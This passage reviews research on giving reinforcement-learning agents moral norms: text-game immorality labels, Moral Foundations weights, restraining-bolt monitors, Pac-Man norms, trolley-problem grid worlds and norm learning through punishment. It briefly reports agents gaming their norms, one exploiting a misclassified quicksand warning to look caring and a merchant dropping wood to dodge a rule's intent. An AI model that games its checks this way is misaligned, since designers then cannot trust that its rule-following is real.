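Ammanabrolu and colleagues responded by ignoring severity and whom the act affected in their main results. Their conclusions were the same when they put severity back. On the original scale, their run of the policy-shaping agent had an immorality of 1.98, close to the 1.90 that Hendrycks and colleagues reported. Disputed labels are therefore unlikely to explain the main effect of policy shaping. They could matter for smaller differences, such as the one between 1.48 and 1.26, especially since much of that difference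 comes from three games. The study also sampled only moments that already had a label, so it could not find immoral acts that the students had missed.

Ammanabrolu and colleagues acknowledge that the games, the labels and Delphi's training data all lean heavily towards Western norms. Of the 71 crowdworkers, 70 per cent were white and 66 per cent were liberal or moderately liberal. When a judge and a benchmark share a cultural background, a good result shows only that the judge suits that background. Hendrycks and colleagues don't present their labels as absolute moral judgements and strongly discourage using them for deployed systems.

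The labels also aren't norms in the full sense, because a command has the same label whether the other characters are outraged or don't notice. The benchmark can therefore test whether an agent knows the content of norms, but an agent could get a perfect result without knowing anything about how norms work.

### Five moral scores instead of one

A single score for immorality hides what was wrong with an act. It also forces a designer to accept someone else's view of how theft compares with disloyalty. Sagar replaced it with five scores, based on Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological theory that divides moral concerns into pairs of virtues and vices:

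- care and harm
- fairness and cheating
- loyalty and betrayal
- authority and subversion
- sanctity and degradation

The designer gives each pair a weight w, and the agent adjusts its Q-values accordingly:

Q′ = Q − 10 × Σ w × (vice − virtue)

For each pair, vice and virtue are 1 if the act shows them and 0 if it doesn't. The five weights add up to 1, so if they are equal, each is 0.2, and an act that is harmful but shows no other vice or virtue loses 2 points of Q-value. Sagar kept the factor of 10 for consistency with Hendrycks and colleagues, but dividing it among five pairs makes the usual adjustment much weaker than their ban. An act that shows one virtue and no vices gains 2 points, which the earlier method did not allow.

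The five scores came from Qwen3-14B, a language model that read short descriptions of the labelled events. Sagar ran it three times and took the majority answer. The runs agreed closely, but this shows only that the model was consistent. Sagar alone checked a sample of 150 verdicts, fully agreeing with 70.7 per cent, partly agreeing with 10 per cent and completely disagreeing with 19.3 per cent.

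In tests on five games, the agent with equal weights completed 6.29 per cent, against 6.55 for an ordinary agent and 5.00 for policy shaping with RoBERTa. Its vice score per point of completion was 0.03, compared with 0.09 and 0.10 for the other two. The comparison with RoBERTa is unfair, however, because Sagar used Qwen's verdicts both to guide the new agent and to score all three. The new agent's guidance therefore matched the scoring by definition, while RoBERTa's predictions could differ from it. These five games also suit RoBERTa badly, since policy shaping lowered their average immorality by only about 16 per cent in the original experiments.

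An agent that gains from apparent virtue can exploit errors in how virtue is classified, as happened in Enchanter. If the player tries to enter a dangerous area, the game blocks the move and prints a warning about quicksand. Qwen classified the warning as care, so the agent became more inclined to walk towards danger. One agent exploited this more than the others and appeared to be the most caring. With Enchanter excluded, all the agents' virtue scores were close to zero. The reduction in vice remained, with a vice score of 0.02 per point of completion compared with 0.06 for the ordinary agent.

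Sagar also tried weights based on the survey answers of American liberals, moderates and conservatives. The liberal weights penalise a harmful act by 2.62 and the conservative ones by 1.95. As expected, the liberal agent accumulated the least harm, at 0.79, and the conservative agent the most, at 0.88. How much the agents cheated didn't follow the weights, possibly because two of them got stuck in a part of a game that involves a lot of cheating.

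The games offer little opportunity to test the other concerns. Harm accounts for 63.5 per cent of the virtues and vices that Qwen identified, loyalty and authority for 0.7 per cent each, and sanctity for 0.1 per cent (a single event). Whatever weight a designer gives loyalty, the agent will behave almost the same in these five games.

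## Can norms be given to the agent as written rules?

A designer who already knows a norm can write it as a rule in a formal language and have a program, called a monitor, check the agent's conduct against it. This avoids relying on a classifier's prediction, which may be wrong, of whether the norm forbids an action given a description of it. An arbitrary norm is no harder to write down than a sensible one. But people still have to know the norm and specify what the rule's terms refer to in the game.

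### Obligations, prohibitions and permissions

The rules come from deontic logic, the branch of logic about what people ought to do and may do. An obligation, O(a), requires a. A prohibition, F(a), forbids a, which is the same as requiring not-a. A permission, P(a), allows a, and here it matters only as an exception to a broader rule. Any of these can have a condition, so O(a | b) requires a when b is true. Some obligations have a deadline. A maintenance obligation requires the agent to keep something true until the deadline, and an achievement obligation requires it to make something true at least once before then.

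Some duties arise only after someone has broken another duty. In an example from *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024), an agent ought to keep a medicine cabinet full, and if it isn't full, the agent ought to place an order next. Logicians call the second duty a contrary-to-duty obligation.

Suppose the courier's neighbourhood has two norms:

- F(trample): do not step on the vegetable bed.
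- O(apologise | just trampled): after stepping on the bed, spend the next step apologising.

The courier can usually go round the bed by the upper row. On some days a cart blocks that row, and the only way to the door is across the bed. The courier should then cross and apologise.

A designer might set a single penalty, p, which the courier receives the first time it breaks either rule. The table compares this with a separate penalty of 1 for each norm, using the earlier reward of 10 and discount of 0.9.

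| Policy | Return without penalties | With a single penalty p | With a penalty of 1 for each norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go round | 5.90 | 5.90 | 5.90 |
| Cross and apologise | 6.56 | 6.56 − 0.9p | 5.66 |
| Cross without apologising | 7.29 | 7.29 − 0.9p | 5.58 |

A single penalty p above 1.54 makes the courier go round when the upper row is open. When the cart is in the way, however, crossing without apologising is better than crossing and apologising, because the courier has already incurred the penalty by the time an apology is due, and apologising only delays the delivery. Raising p doesn't change this, and above 8.1 the courier does better to stay at the gate. With separate penalties, the best policy is to go round when the upper row is open, and to cross and apologise when the cart is in the way. The two penalties can be the same size, as they are here, provided that the courier incurs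 one for each violation.

### How a restraining bolt works

Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024), in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, built a method that keeps the penalties separate. A restraining bolt is a device that makes droids obey in *Star Wars*, and other researchers had already borrowed the name for a method that rewards an agent for satisfying logical formulas. The new version, called a normative restraining bolt, works as follows:

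1. A labelling function lists the basic statements that are true at each step, such as "just trampled" or "apologise".
2. The designer writes a formula for violating each norm. For the duty to apologise, the formula is ♢(just trampled ∧ ¬apologise), which means that at some point the courier has just trampled the bed and does not apologise. The symbol ♢ comes from linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "eventually" and "until" to ordinary logic.
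3. A program converts each formula into a monitor, a small machine with a few possible states. The monitor for the apology needs only "no violation" and "violation". A rule with a deadline also needs a state for "the clock is running".
4. The agent receives the monitor's state along with the state of the game.
5. Whenever a monitor reaches "violation", the program subtracts that norm's penalty from the reward.
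6. The monitor then resets, so that the agent stops paying once it stops breaking the norm, and pays again only if it breaks the norm again.

Giving the agent the monitor's state also helps with norms that depend on the past, like the one about the kitchen, the hall and the garden. The program works out from the formula which facts about the past to add to the state, so the designer no longer has to.

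The researchers tested the method on a merchant that gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market across the map. Bandits attack in certain areas. One pair of norms forbids the merchant from entering a dangerous area and requires it to give up its goods if attacked there. With penalties of 5 and 120, the merchant surrendered its goods in a dangerous area it had to cross, then avoided a second one when it had a choice. Without the reset, it would have had no reason to avoid the second area, because the monitor would have stayed in "violation" after the first and kept applying the penalty whichever way the merchant went.

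The designer expresses a permission by adding a reward that cancels a penalty. For example, the merchant lost 100 points for cutting wood but got them back if it was carrying none, so it cut wood only once.

Neufeld and colleagues penalise violations because rewarding compliance can backfire, as the bonus for innocent actions did in the lamp game. In their example, the merchant must not cut wood and earns a reward r for every step on which it obeys. Leaving the tree alone is worthwhile only if r is above 103.1. But unless r is below 60.0, the merchant does better to stay among the bandits, collecting r each time it tries and fails to escape, so no value of r meets both conditions.

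Designers previously had to find the penalties by trial and error. In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan treated each norm as a separate objective, which let an algorithm calculate the penalties needed to enforce a given order of priority. A designer can also switch off a norm after training by setting its penalty to zero. Neufeld and colleagues proved that if every situation offers an action that is best for all the norms at once, some policy minimises the violations of every norm, counting later violations for less. That policy may still violate norms, and the proof does not guarantee that an agent will find it.

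### Pac-Man as a vegan

In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player eats food pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. After eating a special power pellet, the player can also eat the ghosts, for 200 points each. Researchers have used this temptation to test norms since 2019, when Noothigattu and colleagues used inverse reinforcement learning to teach an agent not to eat ghosts. Their agent ate an average of 0.03 ghosts per game. In 2021, Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced a supervisor that corrects an agent's choices according to written norms. In results published in 2022, their agents averaged 0.02 and 0.04 violations.

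*Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, 2026) used a smaller maze, where ghosts are harder to avoid. The maze has two ghosts and two power pellets, so Pac-Man can eat at most four ghosts in a game. The paper combined restraining bolts with a deep Q-network (DQN), which estimates Q-values with a neural network, and with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which adjusts the policy directly in limited steps.

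The experiments used four written norms in various combinations. "Vegan" forbids eating ghosts. A permission makes an exception to "vegan" by allowing Pac-Man to eat blue ghosts. "Hungry" requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost before scoring 100 points, so it conflicts with "vegan". "Penalty" is a contrary-to-duty obligation to give up a turn after eating a ghost. The results below are averages over 20 trained agents that each played 10,000 games.

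| Norms | Algorithm | Ghosts eaten per game | Games that violate "hungry" | Games won | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 | 65% | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 | 73% | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN | 0.009 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.005 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Hungry and vegan | DQN | 0.09 | 41% | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry and vegan | PPO | 1.03 | 4% | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | DQN | 0.86 | 12% | 77% | 856 |
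| Hungry, vegan and penalty | PPO | 1.10 | 3% | 90% | 1,030 |

The vegan agents ate almost no ghosts. Their scores fell by over 600 points, but the ordinary agents had earned more than 700 points from eating ghosts, so the vegan agents played the rest of the game slightly better.

When "hungry" and "vegan" conflict, the researchers give priority to "hungry", so the ideal agent eats exactly one ghost. PPO came close to this. DQN looks better if we count only the ghosts eaten, but it avoided eating ghosts largely because it played badly. In at least half of its games, it neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points.

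The contrary-to-duty obligation, which required agents to give up a turn after eating a ghost, worked very well. Agents trained without norms almost never gave up the turn. With the norm in force, PPO agents failed to give it up about 3 times per 1,000 games, and DQN agents never failed.

PPO handled the permission less well than DQN. On average, DQN ate 1.90 of the two blue ghosts it could eat, while PPO ate only 0.73. Neufeld and colleagues suggest that PPO had more trouble telling the ghosts apart. If so, the agent had the exception but couldn't always detect when it applied.

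They also compared their agents with two existing methods that plan with written rules, policy fixes and OFTEN-DeepRL. Under the vegan norm, policy fixes averaged 0.19 violations and OFTEN-DeepRL averaged 0.06. When eating blue ghosts was allowed, the results were closer, at 0.05 for policy fixes, 0.03 for OFTEN-DeepRL, 0.053 for their DQN agent and 0.024 for their PPO agent. The two existing methods used fewer training steps but needed an abstract model of the game, which restraining bolts do not require.

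Choosing the penalties took a lot of computing. The 2025 algorithm was impractical for this maze because it had needed up to 256 gigabytes of memory for two norms in a simpler game. The researchers instead tried 100 combinations of penalties for each set of norms and trained five agents with each combination. A long training run takes about five hours on one processor core, so the search for a difficult set of norms takes about 2,500 hours of processor time.

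They scored each combination by weighting a norm ten times as heavily as the one ranked just below it. They avoided a strict ranking because it can make an agent useless. A self-driving car that put avoiding collisions strictly above everything else would never leave the garage, since even a tiny extra risk would outweigh the benefit of any journey.

The agents in the table received a prepared list of facts, such as where the ghosts were. When DQN learned from images of the screen instead, it still followed the vegan norm, with 0.0009 violations per game, but training failed to produce good agents for the conflicting norms. Even when DQN learned from images, the game program supplied the labels for the monitors. The researchers leave recognising those labels from images to future work, and warn that a faulty labelling function could lead to punishment for innocent actions or to missed violations.

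### Pinocchio's advisors

The Pac-Man norms have at most one exception, but everyday norms often have many. A ban on speeding may not apply in an emergency, and may apply again if the emergency turns out to be false. The doctoral thesis *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) handles exceptions with a system called π-NoCCHIO, in which several advisors represent stakeholders such as the user, the manufacturer and the police. The advisors supply arguments about whether a norm applies in the current situation. One argument can defeat a norm, and another can defeat that argument and bring the norm back into force. The agent learns to do its task under the resulting norms. Alcaraz tested it in several versions of a taxi game.

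The norms must be explicit, and Alcaraz concedes that designers often have to write them by hand. The reasons for exceptions can be even harder to list, so the thesis includes an algorithm that extracts them from the advisors' decisions. This reduces the work of writing exceptions, but the algorithm still needs decisions to learn from.

Exceptions also let the agent game the norms, which Alcaraz calls norm avoidance. For example, if the merchant is allowed to cut wood only when it is carrying none, it could drop its wood before reaching each new tree. No monitor would record a violation, although the rule's author probably wanted to save the trees.

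### Ranking the norms

*MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026) contains 98 small grid worlds based on the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it, killing others instead. The agent earns 100 points for reaching a goal square, and loses 1 point per step and 100 if the trolley hits it. Other people's deaths don't affect this score.

A separate score measures how well the agent follows a ranked list of norms. Each norm's weight is large enough that even a small improvement on it outweighs everything ranked below. In one scenario, the agent can do nothing and let five people die, pull a lever so that three others die instead, or push one person in front of the trolley. One norm forbids causing harm by pushing someone, and another says to minimise deaths. Whichever comes first has a weight of 200 and the other has a weight of 1,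 which gives these scores:

| Choice | Deaths | Score if "don't push" ranks first | Score if "minimise deaths" ranks first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 0.995 | 0.005 |
| Pull the lever | 3 | 0.997 | 0.403 |
| Push one person | 1 | 0.004 | 0.796 |

Reversing the order of the norms changes the best choice from pulling the lever to pushing someone. The ranking also means that some large differences barely affect the score. When "don't push" ranks first, saving two lives by pulling the lever adds only 0.002.

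Rosen and colleagues report results for 14 combinations of a scenario and a ranked list. The averages over all 14 are:

| Agent | Average moral score |
|---|---|
| PPO with a penalty for violations | 0.91 |
| Constrained policy optimisation | 0.74 |
| Random actions | 0.45 |
| PPO with an automatically adjusted penalty | 0.25 |
| PPO trained on the task alone | 0.23 |

In 12 of the 14 combinations, an agent acting at random scored better than one trained only to reach the goal. Constrained policy optimisation and PPO with an adjusted penalty both try to keep violations below a set limit, but the adjusted-penalty version did little better than PPO without any norms. PPO with an ordinary penalty had the highest score in every case. Its penalty came from the same ranked norms as the final score, so this shows that an agent can learn a ranking someone has written for it, but not that it could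 work out the right ranking itself. These moral scores don't show how often each agent reached its goal. Rosen and colleagues acknowledge that a strict ranking can't represent a dilemma between equally important norms.

### The same norms in a shop and a factory

Writing norms is less work if a designer can reuse them. In *Robby is Not a Robber (anymore)*, Tomic, Pecora and Saffiotti (2019) wrote norms for a shop without mentioning any particular robot or product. The buyer must pick up the goods and then pay at the place of payment. A separate list, called a grounding, specifies what these words refer to. At first, the buyer was a simulated robot called Robby and the goods were a pack of batteries.

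The grounding also reduced what the agent had to observe. Robby normally received 162 numbers describing its surroundings, and only one of ten training runs succeeded. Limiting the details to things named in the grounding cut the input to 39 numbers, and almost every run succeeded.

The researchers then changed "goods" from the batteries to a drill, and Robby bought the drill without further training. Next, they moved the policy to a factory yard, where a slower robot called Forky had to lift a box from a conveyor belt and take it to a container's hatch. In the new grounding, Forky was the buyer and the box was the goods. Lifting the box counted as getting the goods, and leaving it at the hatch counted as paying. The norms and the trained network stayed the same. Forky delivered the box in most attempts, while training from scratch in the yard achieved nothing significant in 4 million steps.

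This is real transfer to a new game, but it doesn't test whether an agent will resist a temptation to break a norm. Tomic and colleagues gave the main reward only when the robot had fulfilled every norm, so following the norms was the whole task, and Robby earned nothing by leaving without paying. Forky had learned to fetch one thing and then take it to another, which was useful in both games but wasn't really paying.

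### What someone still has to supply

Written rules make an agent easier to inspect. A monitor's record shows which norm the agent broke and at which step, whereas a classifier's low score for "go south" doesn't show why the move was wrong. A designer can also check duties that a well-behaved agent would seldom face, such as contrary-to-duty obligations, which apply once the agent has broken another duty. *Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* describes forcing an agent to make a move that breaks its first duty, then verifying whether the contrary-to-duty obligation holds from there.

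These benefits depend on accurate labels. A program can detect with certainty when Pac-Man has eaten a ghost, but not when a customer has been rude. To use "rude" in a rule, a designer would need a classifier to recognise rudeness, and the monitor would repeat the classifier's mistakes. In the lamp game, no penalty worked when there were too many false alarms, and writing the norm against theft in formal logic would not have changed that.

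Written rules also give an agent only the first kind of prior knowledge, the content of particular norms. If the courier's neighbours start objecting to whistling, their scoldings don't affect the monitors, so the courier can keep whistling without penalty until someone writes a new rule.

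## Can agents learn norms from one another's punishments?

The neighbours' objections to whistling had no effect on the courier because scoldings didn't lower its score. If each scolding took away points, the courier could learn to stop whistling by trial and error, without a written rule or a classifier. Researchers have run experiments of this kind with whole populations of agents. The agents begin with no norms and random network weights, and learn to avoid forbidden acts and punish agents that commit them. These results are the strongest evidence against the view that agents need prior knowledge of norms, though how strong depends on what the experimenters built in.

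### A poisonous berry

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022), eight agents forage for berries on a small map. The berries come in 24 colours and grow back quickly, so the agents don't have to compete for them. Each berry is worth 4 points. Pink berries are poisonous, and 100 steps after an agent eats one, every berry it eats is worth only 1 point. By then the agent has eaten many other berries, and nothing on the screen shows that it has been poisoned.

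Any agent can fire a beam at another agent nearby. A hit costs the shooter 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three versions of the game:

- With no taboo, firing the beam never pays.
- With one taboo, an agent that eats a pink berry changes colour. The other agents can see this mark, but the agent itself can't. Whoever hits a marked agent collects 35 points, for a net gain of 15, and the mark disappears.
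- With two taboos, eating one particular harmless berry also marks the agent. This second taboo is an arbitrary norm.

The punishers are third parties, since nobody else is worse off when an agent eats a pink berry.

The rewards suggest that agents have to learn to punish before they learn to obey. A shot gains 15 points if the target has a mark and loses 20 if it doesn't, so shooting gains points on average only if more than 57 per cent of the targets have marks. An agent that shoots at random will lose points. Eating a taboo berry earns at most 4 points more than leaving it alone, so it becomes the worse choice once the others punish more than about 11 per cent of violations. Until the others can find and hit marked agents that often, an agent has little reason to respect the taboo. The populations did learn in this order, as they first stopped shooting unmarked agents, then became better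 at hitting marked ones, and only then ate fewer taboo berries.

Each population had 12 agents with separate neural networks, and eight of them played in each 1,000-step game. Each of the two versions with taboos had 15 populations. The first fifth of training took 200 million steps, so the full training took about a billion, or roughly a million games per agent.

The agents learned to avoid the poison only when there was a taboo. The time they spent poisoned then fell quickly, and the group eventually earned more reward than a group without taboos, even after accounting for the reward lost to punishment. The punishment replaces a delayed, confusing harm with a large penalty soon after the act. Köster and colleagues compare the taboo to the custom of soaking maize in an alkaline solution, which protects people's health in many cultures although they often don't know why it works.

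The failure without a taboo may be due as much to the training method as to the poison. The networks learned from stretches of play 100 steps long, and the poison also took 100 steps to act, so a stretch that included eating the pink berry would end before the poison took effect. An agent that learned from longer stretches might have learned to avoid the berry without a taboo.

### Why a pointless taboo helped

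Surprisingly, groups with two taboos did better for a while than groups with one, even though they spent time and points punishing a harmless act. The researchers divided training into ten equal periods and found higher group rewards with two taboos in the fourth, fifth and sixth. The reported statistics correspond to differences of about 1.4, 1.2 and 0.9 standard deviations between populations. The difference in the sixth period was no longer significant after a correction for ten comparisons, and groups with two taboos had no significant advantage in the final four periods.

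Köster and colleagues explain this by distinguishing enforcing norms from complying with them. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so practice with one taboo improves enforcement of the other. Compliance is specific to each taboo, because an agent has to learn which berries to avoid. A second taboo leads to more violations early on, which gives the agents more practice at punishing. Once they punish quickly and reliably, each agent learns more easily to avoid pink berries.

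The differences between populations fit this explanation. Among populations with one taboo, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent much less time poisoned in the second fifth, with a correlation of −0.79. With two taboos, the correlation was only −0.39, which could be due to chance in a sample of 15. The two-taboo populations all punished a lot, so there was less variation to explain.

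At various points in training, the researchers also tested agents outside the game, placing each in an otherwise empty room with a single object for up to 30 steps. The agents did not learn during these tests. Agents from both versions with taboos avoided pink berries even with nobody there to punish them, so they had learned something about the berry and not just to behave when others were watching. Agents trained with two taboos avoided the pink berry more than agents trained with one, and were quicker to punish a marked agent.

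Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020) varied the game in an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*. The benefit of the arbitrary taboo tended to grow with more players, more kinds of berry or a longer delay before the poison worked, though not steadily. It was greatest with eight players, the number in the main experiment, so the main result comes from a favourable setting. They also report that some populations with one taboo went back to shooting unmarked agents after learning not to, while populations with two taboos did not.

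If the benefit comes from practice at enforcement, the extra taboo doesn't have to be pointless. Making pink berries more common early in training might help just as much. The experiment didn't test this, so it gives more direct evidence that practice at enforcement helps than that arbitrary norms do.

*Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield, 2018) gives an older argument for arbitrary norms, based on what people learn by watching rules being enforced rather than on practice. Members of a group need to know whether it still enforces its important rules, but they may rarely see anyone break one. Arbitrary rules give them more chances to find out. Suppose a group that enforces its rules punishes 80 per cent of violations, and a group that has largely stopped enforcing them punishes 20 per cent. A member who at first thinks the two equally likely will be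 80 per cent sure that the group enforces its rules after seeing one thief punished. Seeing two breaches of the dress code punished as well raises this to 98 per cent, provided that the group enforces all its rules or none of them.

In one simulation, groups with enough arbitrary rules were better at keeping their members after an event reduced confidence that rules would be enforced, provided the rules required little effort and punishment. These agents already reason about whether a group enforces its rules, so they start with some knowledge of how norms work. The berry-eating agents have no concept of a rule, so they are the better test of learning norms without prior knowledge.

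### What the berry game supplied

The agents learned to see, move, aim, punish and comply, starting from random weights. But they did not work out what counted as a violation, because the game marked every agent that ate a taboo berry and no others. Designers of text games have no such perfect way to detect violations. The game also rewarded agents for punishing. Köster and colleagues acknowledge both points and call the reward "hefty".

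They defend the design with the example of medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly declare an act unlawful, but ordinary citizens had to carry out the punishment. Communities like this exist, and an agent could learn to live in one. The experiment therefore shows that agents can learn to follow even an arbitrary norm without prior knowledge, as long as others recognise violations reliably and have a reason to punish them.

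This is consistent with the earlier counting argument, which showed only that learning without assumptions takes a lot of experience. The berry game has 24 colours whose meanings never change, and agents have about a million games in which to try them. Each population's taboos also stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show whether an agent that had learned two taboos would learn a third faster.

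### Learning what the group punishes

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, trained agents without a perfect judge. In their games, no act is wrong until the agents start punishing it. Each agent has its own classifier, which learns to predict from a view of the scene whether the group would punish the agent in front of it. Whenever one agent is close enough to zap another, every agent's classifier gets a record of the scene and of whether a zap followed, as training data. The classifier treats a zap as disapproval and the absence of one as approval.

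The agent then receives an extra reward for agreeing with the group:

- +α if it zaps someone and its classifier puts the probability of disapproval at 0.5 or more
- −β if it zaps someone and the classifier puts the probability below 0.5
- 0 if it doesn't zap anyone

In most experiments, β was twice α. The threshold can turn a weak tendency into a firm norm. Suppose agents happen to zap blue-berry planters at 60 per cent of their opportunities. Once the classifiers learn this, every such zap earns a bonus, so the share rises further. If the agents had started at 40 per cent, each zap would have incurred a penalty and they would have stopped zapping blue-berry planters. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect.

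In one of their two games, agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. A colour grows faster the more of the map it covers, so the group does best by agreeing on one. Half the agents get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and the other half get twice as much from green. Planting also takes time that an agent could spend eating, so each would rather leave the work to others. An agent takes on the colour it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, which makes shirkers easy to spot. The first zap freezes an agent for 25 steps. A second zap soon afterwards removes it from the game for another 25 steps and deducts 10 points.

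Across 20 runs, groups with the classifier and the bonus came closer to planting a single colour than groups without them, and earned more. The most common colour covered more than half of the berry patches on average. The result was similar across ten runs of the other game, in which agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up. The number of zaps was about the same in the berry game and rose in the pollution game, so the improvement must have come from better-aimed punishment rather than less of it.

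Some groups settled on blue, which no agent likes best. If the agents happen to plant blue early on and punish those who plant nothing, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved, and the agents then enforce it. Agents that learn norms from one another's punishments can therefore learn bad norms and enforce them as firmly as good ones.

The researchers also had to stop training the classifiers after 50 million steps. When training continued, the group's reward rose sharply at first and then fell. The researchers suggest that once punishment has suppressed an act, the classifier gets no more examples of it and stops predicting the group's disapproval, so the act returns. Freezing the classifier avoids this, but the classifier then can't adjust if the group's norms change later.

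### Is the urge to join in a form of knowledge?

Nobody told these agents which colour to plant, so they had no prior knowledge of what their norms would require. It is harder to tell whether they had prior knowledge of how norms work.

The classifier is built on the assumption that members of the group disapprove of the same things, so a zap between two strangers is evidence about what everyone would punish. It is also built on the assumption that behaviour is either approved or disapproved. The bonus gives the agent a reason to act on the classifier's output. An agent trained from scratch starts with neither the assumptions nor the bonus. In these experiments, the same learning method did worse without the classifier and bonus, so trial and error did not make up for their absence.

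One could object that an urge is not knowledge. A person can laugh because everyone else is laughing, without believing anything about humour. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* similarly explains how people begin to enforce norms. Familiar behaviour makes an observer feel good and therefore friendlier towards the person doing it, while unfamiliar behaviour has the opposite effect. If this is right, people can begin enforcing norms without any idea of a norm, and an agent might need only a mild dislike of the unexpected.

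Vinitsky and colleagues built their agents to keep a model of what the whole group disapproves of. This seems to count as prior knowledge of how norms are enforced. Compliance, however, is not built in. The agents get no bonus for obeying, and they learn to obey by trial and error, only because they lose time and points when zapped.

The public record of punishments is less essential. In the pollution game, groups in which each agent's classifier learned only from punishments that agent saw still did better than groups without classifiers, though not as well as groups with the full record.

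Köster and colleagues discuss where a reward for punishing might come from if it isn't built into the game. For example, a group might also punish members who fail to punish violations. They conjecture that their agents would learn to do this if such members were marked too. But the game would have to mark those members and reward agents for punishing them, so it would still need a built-in reward, now for punishing those who fail to punish.

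### Assuming that the rules are shared

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan build much more prior knowledge into their agents, which assume that shared norms exist and infer what they are by Bayes' rule, without any punishments. In the main experiment, a newcomer to the simulated orchard watches three experienced agents for 300 steps. It is given 68 candidate norms, starts with a 5 per cent belief in each, and obeys a norm once its belief in that norm reaches 95 per cent.

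One candidate norm on the list forbids stepping onto a square that holds an apple and belongs to someone else. Suppose the newcomer sees an experienced agent standing next to such a square. The agent can take the apple or step somewhere else. An apple in the orchard is worth 1 point, and an agent loses 1 point when it breaks a norm it believes in. If we ignore later rewards and the small penalty for moving, taking the apple is worth 1 point without the norm and 0 with it, while stepping elsewhere is worth 0 either way.

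The newcomer assumes that agents usually, but not always, choose the better option. More precisely, the probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power of its value. Without the norm, the agent takes the apple with probability e/(e + 1), or 0.73. With the norm, the two options have the same value, so the probability is 0.5. Bayes' rule then gives:

| What the agent does | Probability if the norm exists | Probability if it doesn't | Newcomer's belief, starting from 5% |
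|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the apple | 0.50 | 0.27 | 8.9% |
| Takes the apple | 0.50 | 0.73 | 3.5% |

The 8.9 per cent, for example, is 0.05 × 0.50 divided by (0.05 × 0.50 + 0.95 × 0.27). Nine acts of restraint in a row would raise the belief to 93 per cent and a tenth would raise it to 96 per cent, at which point the newcomer starts to leave other people's apples alone. One violation along the way raises the number of acts of restraint needed only from ten to eleven, because the newcomer expects people to break norms now and then.

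The newcomer assumes that norms are shared, so it can pool evidence from the three agents, and the ten acts of restraint can come from any of them.

After 300 steps, the newcomer had identified, on average, 83 per cent of the five norms that the experienced agents followed. But only 32 per cent of the norms it believed in were among those five. Some of the extra norms were harmless because they followed from a real one. For example, an agent that must clean the river when it is 30 per cent polluted must also clean it at 40 per cent. Others were mistakes. For instance, newcomers concluded that nobody may move when the river is more than 55 per cent polluted, a situation that rarely arose because the cleaner kept the river clean.

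The same arithmetic shows how easily such mistakes happen. Another candidate rule on the list forbids stepping onto any square that belongs to someone else, with or without an apple. If an agent stays off someone else's empty square, where it had nothing to gain, the newcomer's belief in this wider ban still rises from 5 to 7.1 per cent. In this simple model, an agent that avoids something for its own reasons always provides some evidence of a ban, and the evidence adds up over many steps.

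The newcomer made the opposite mistake about a farmer's duty to pay the cleaner. The farmer had to run after the cleaner to hand over the apples and often failed, so after 300 steps the newcomer was only about 40 per cent confident that the duty existed. A person would probably have seen that the farmer was trying to pay.

Other experiments tested whether norms could outlast the agents that followed them. Older agents "died" and newcomers replaced them. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but obligations faded even when they lived for 600 steps. Obligations were harder to pass on because each applied to a single role, which gave a newcomer few agents to learn from. Every ten steps, agents also reconsidered which norms to follow, so they often abandoned an obligation halfway through.

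When Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan put three learners together with no experienced agents, the learners still converged on shared norms, many of them pointless. One was a ban on moving while facing east, which seems to have emerged in 6 of the 13 runs. (The published table gives 0.46 per cent, presumably an error for 46 per cent.) Each agent tried out norms at random, and the others took its behaviour as evidence that the norms were real.

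### How much does the assumption speed up learning?

The three studies differ both in what the designers supplied and in how much experience the agents needed.

| | Köster and colleagues | Vinitsky and colleagues | Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| How agents identify violations | The game marks them | They learn to predict the group's zaps | They choose from a list of 68 norms |
| Why they punish | 15 points for each hit on a marked agent | A bonus for agreeing with the group | They don't punish |
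| Why they comply | A hit costs 35 points | Zaps cost time and points | Breaking a norm has a built-in cost |
| Length of training or observation | About 1 billion steps | About 450 million steps | 300 steps |

The last row makes the assumption of shared norms look more valuable than it is, because most of the difference has other causes. The agents in the first two studies had to learn to see and move as well as to follow norms. The newcomer in the orchard could already plan its route, saw the whole map, knew what the other agents wanted and had a short list of possible norms that included the correct ones.

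Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan contrast their 300 steps with the millions needed by agents that learn norms by trial and error, but they take the second figure from earlier work on other games. They did not run an agent in their own orchard without the assumption that norms are shared. A fairer test would use the same planner and list of norms, and change only whether the newcomer treats the others' behaviour as evidence of shared rules. So far we know that agents with a lot of built-in knowledge learn norms quickly, but not how much of that speed comes from assuming that norms are shared.

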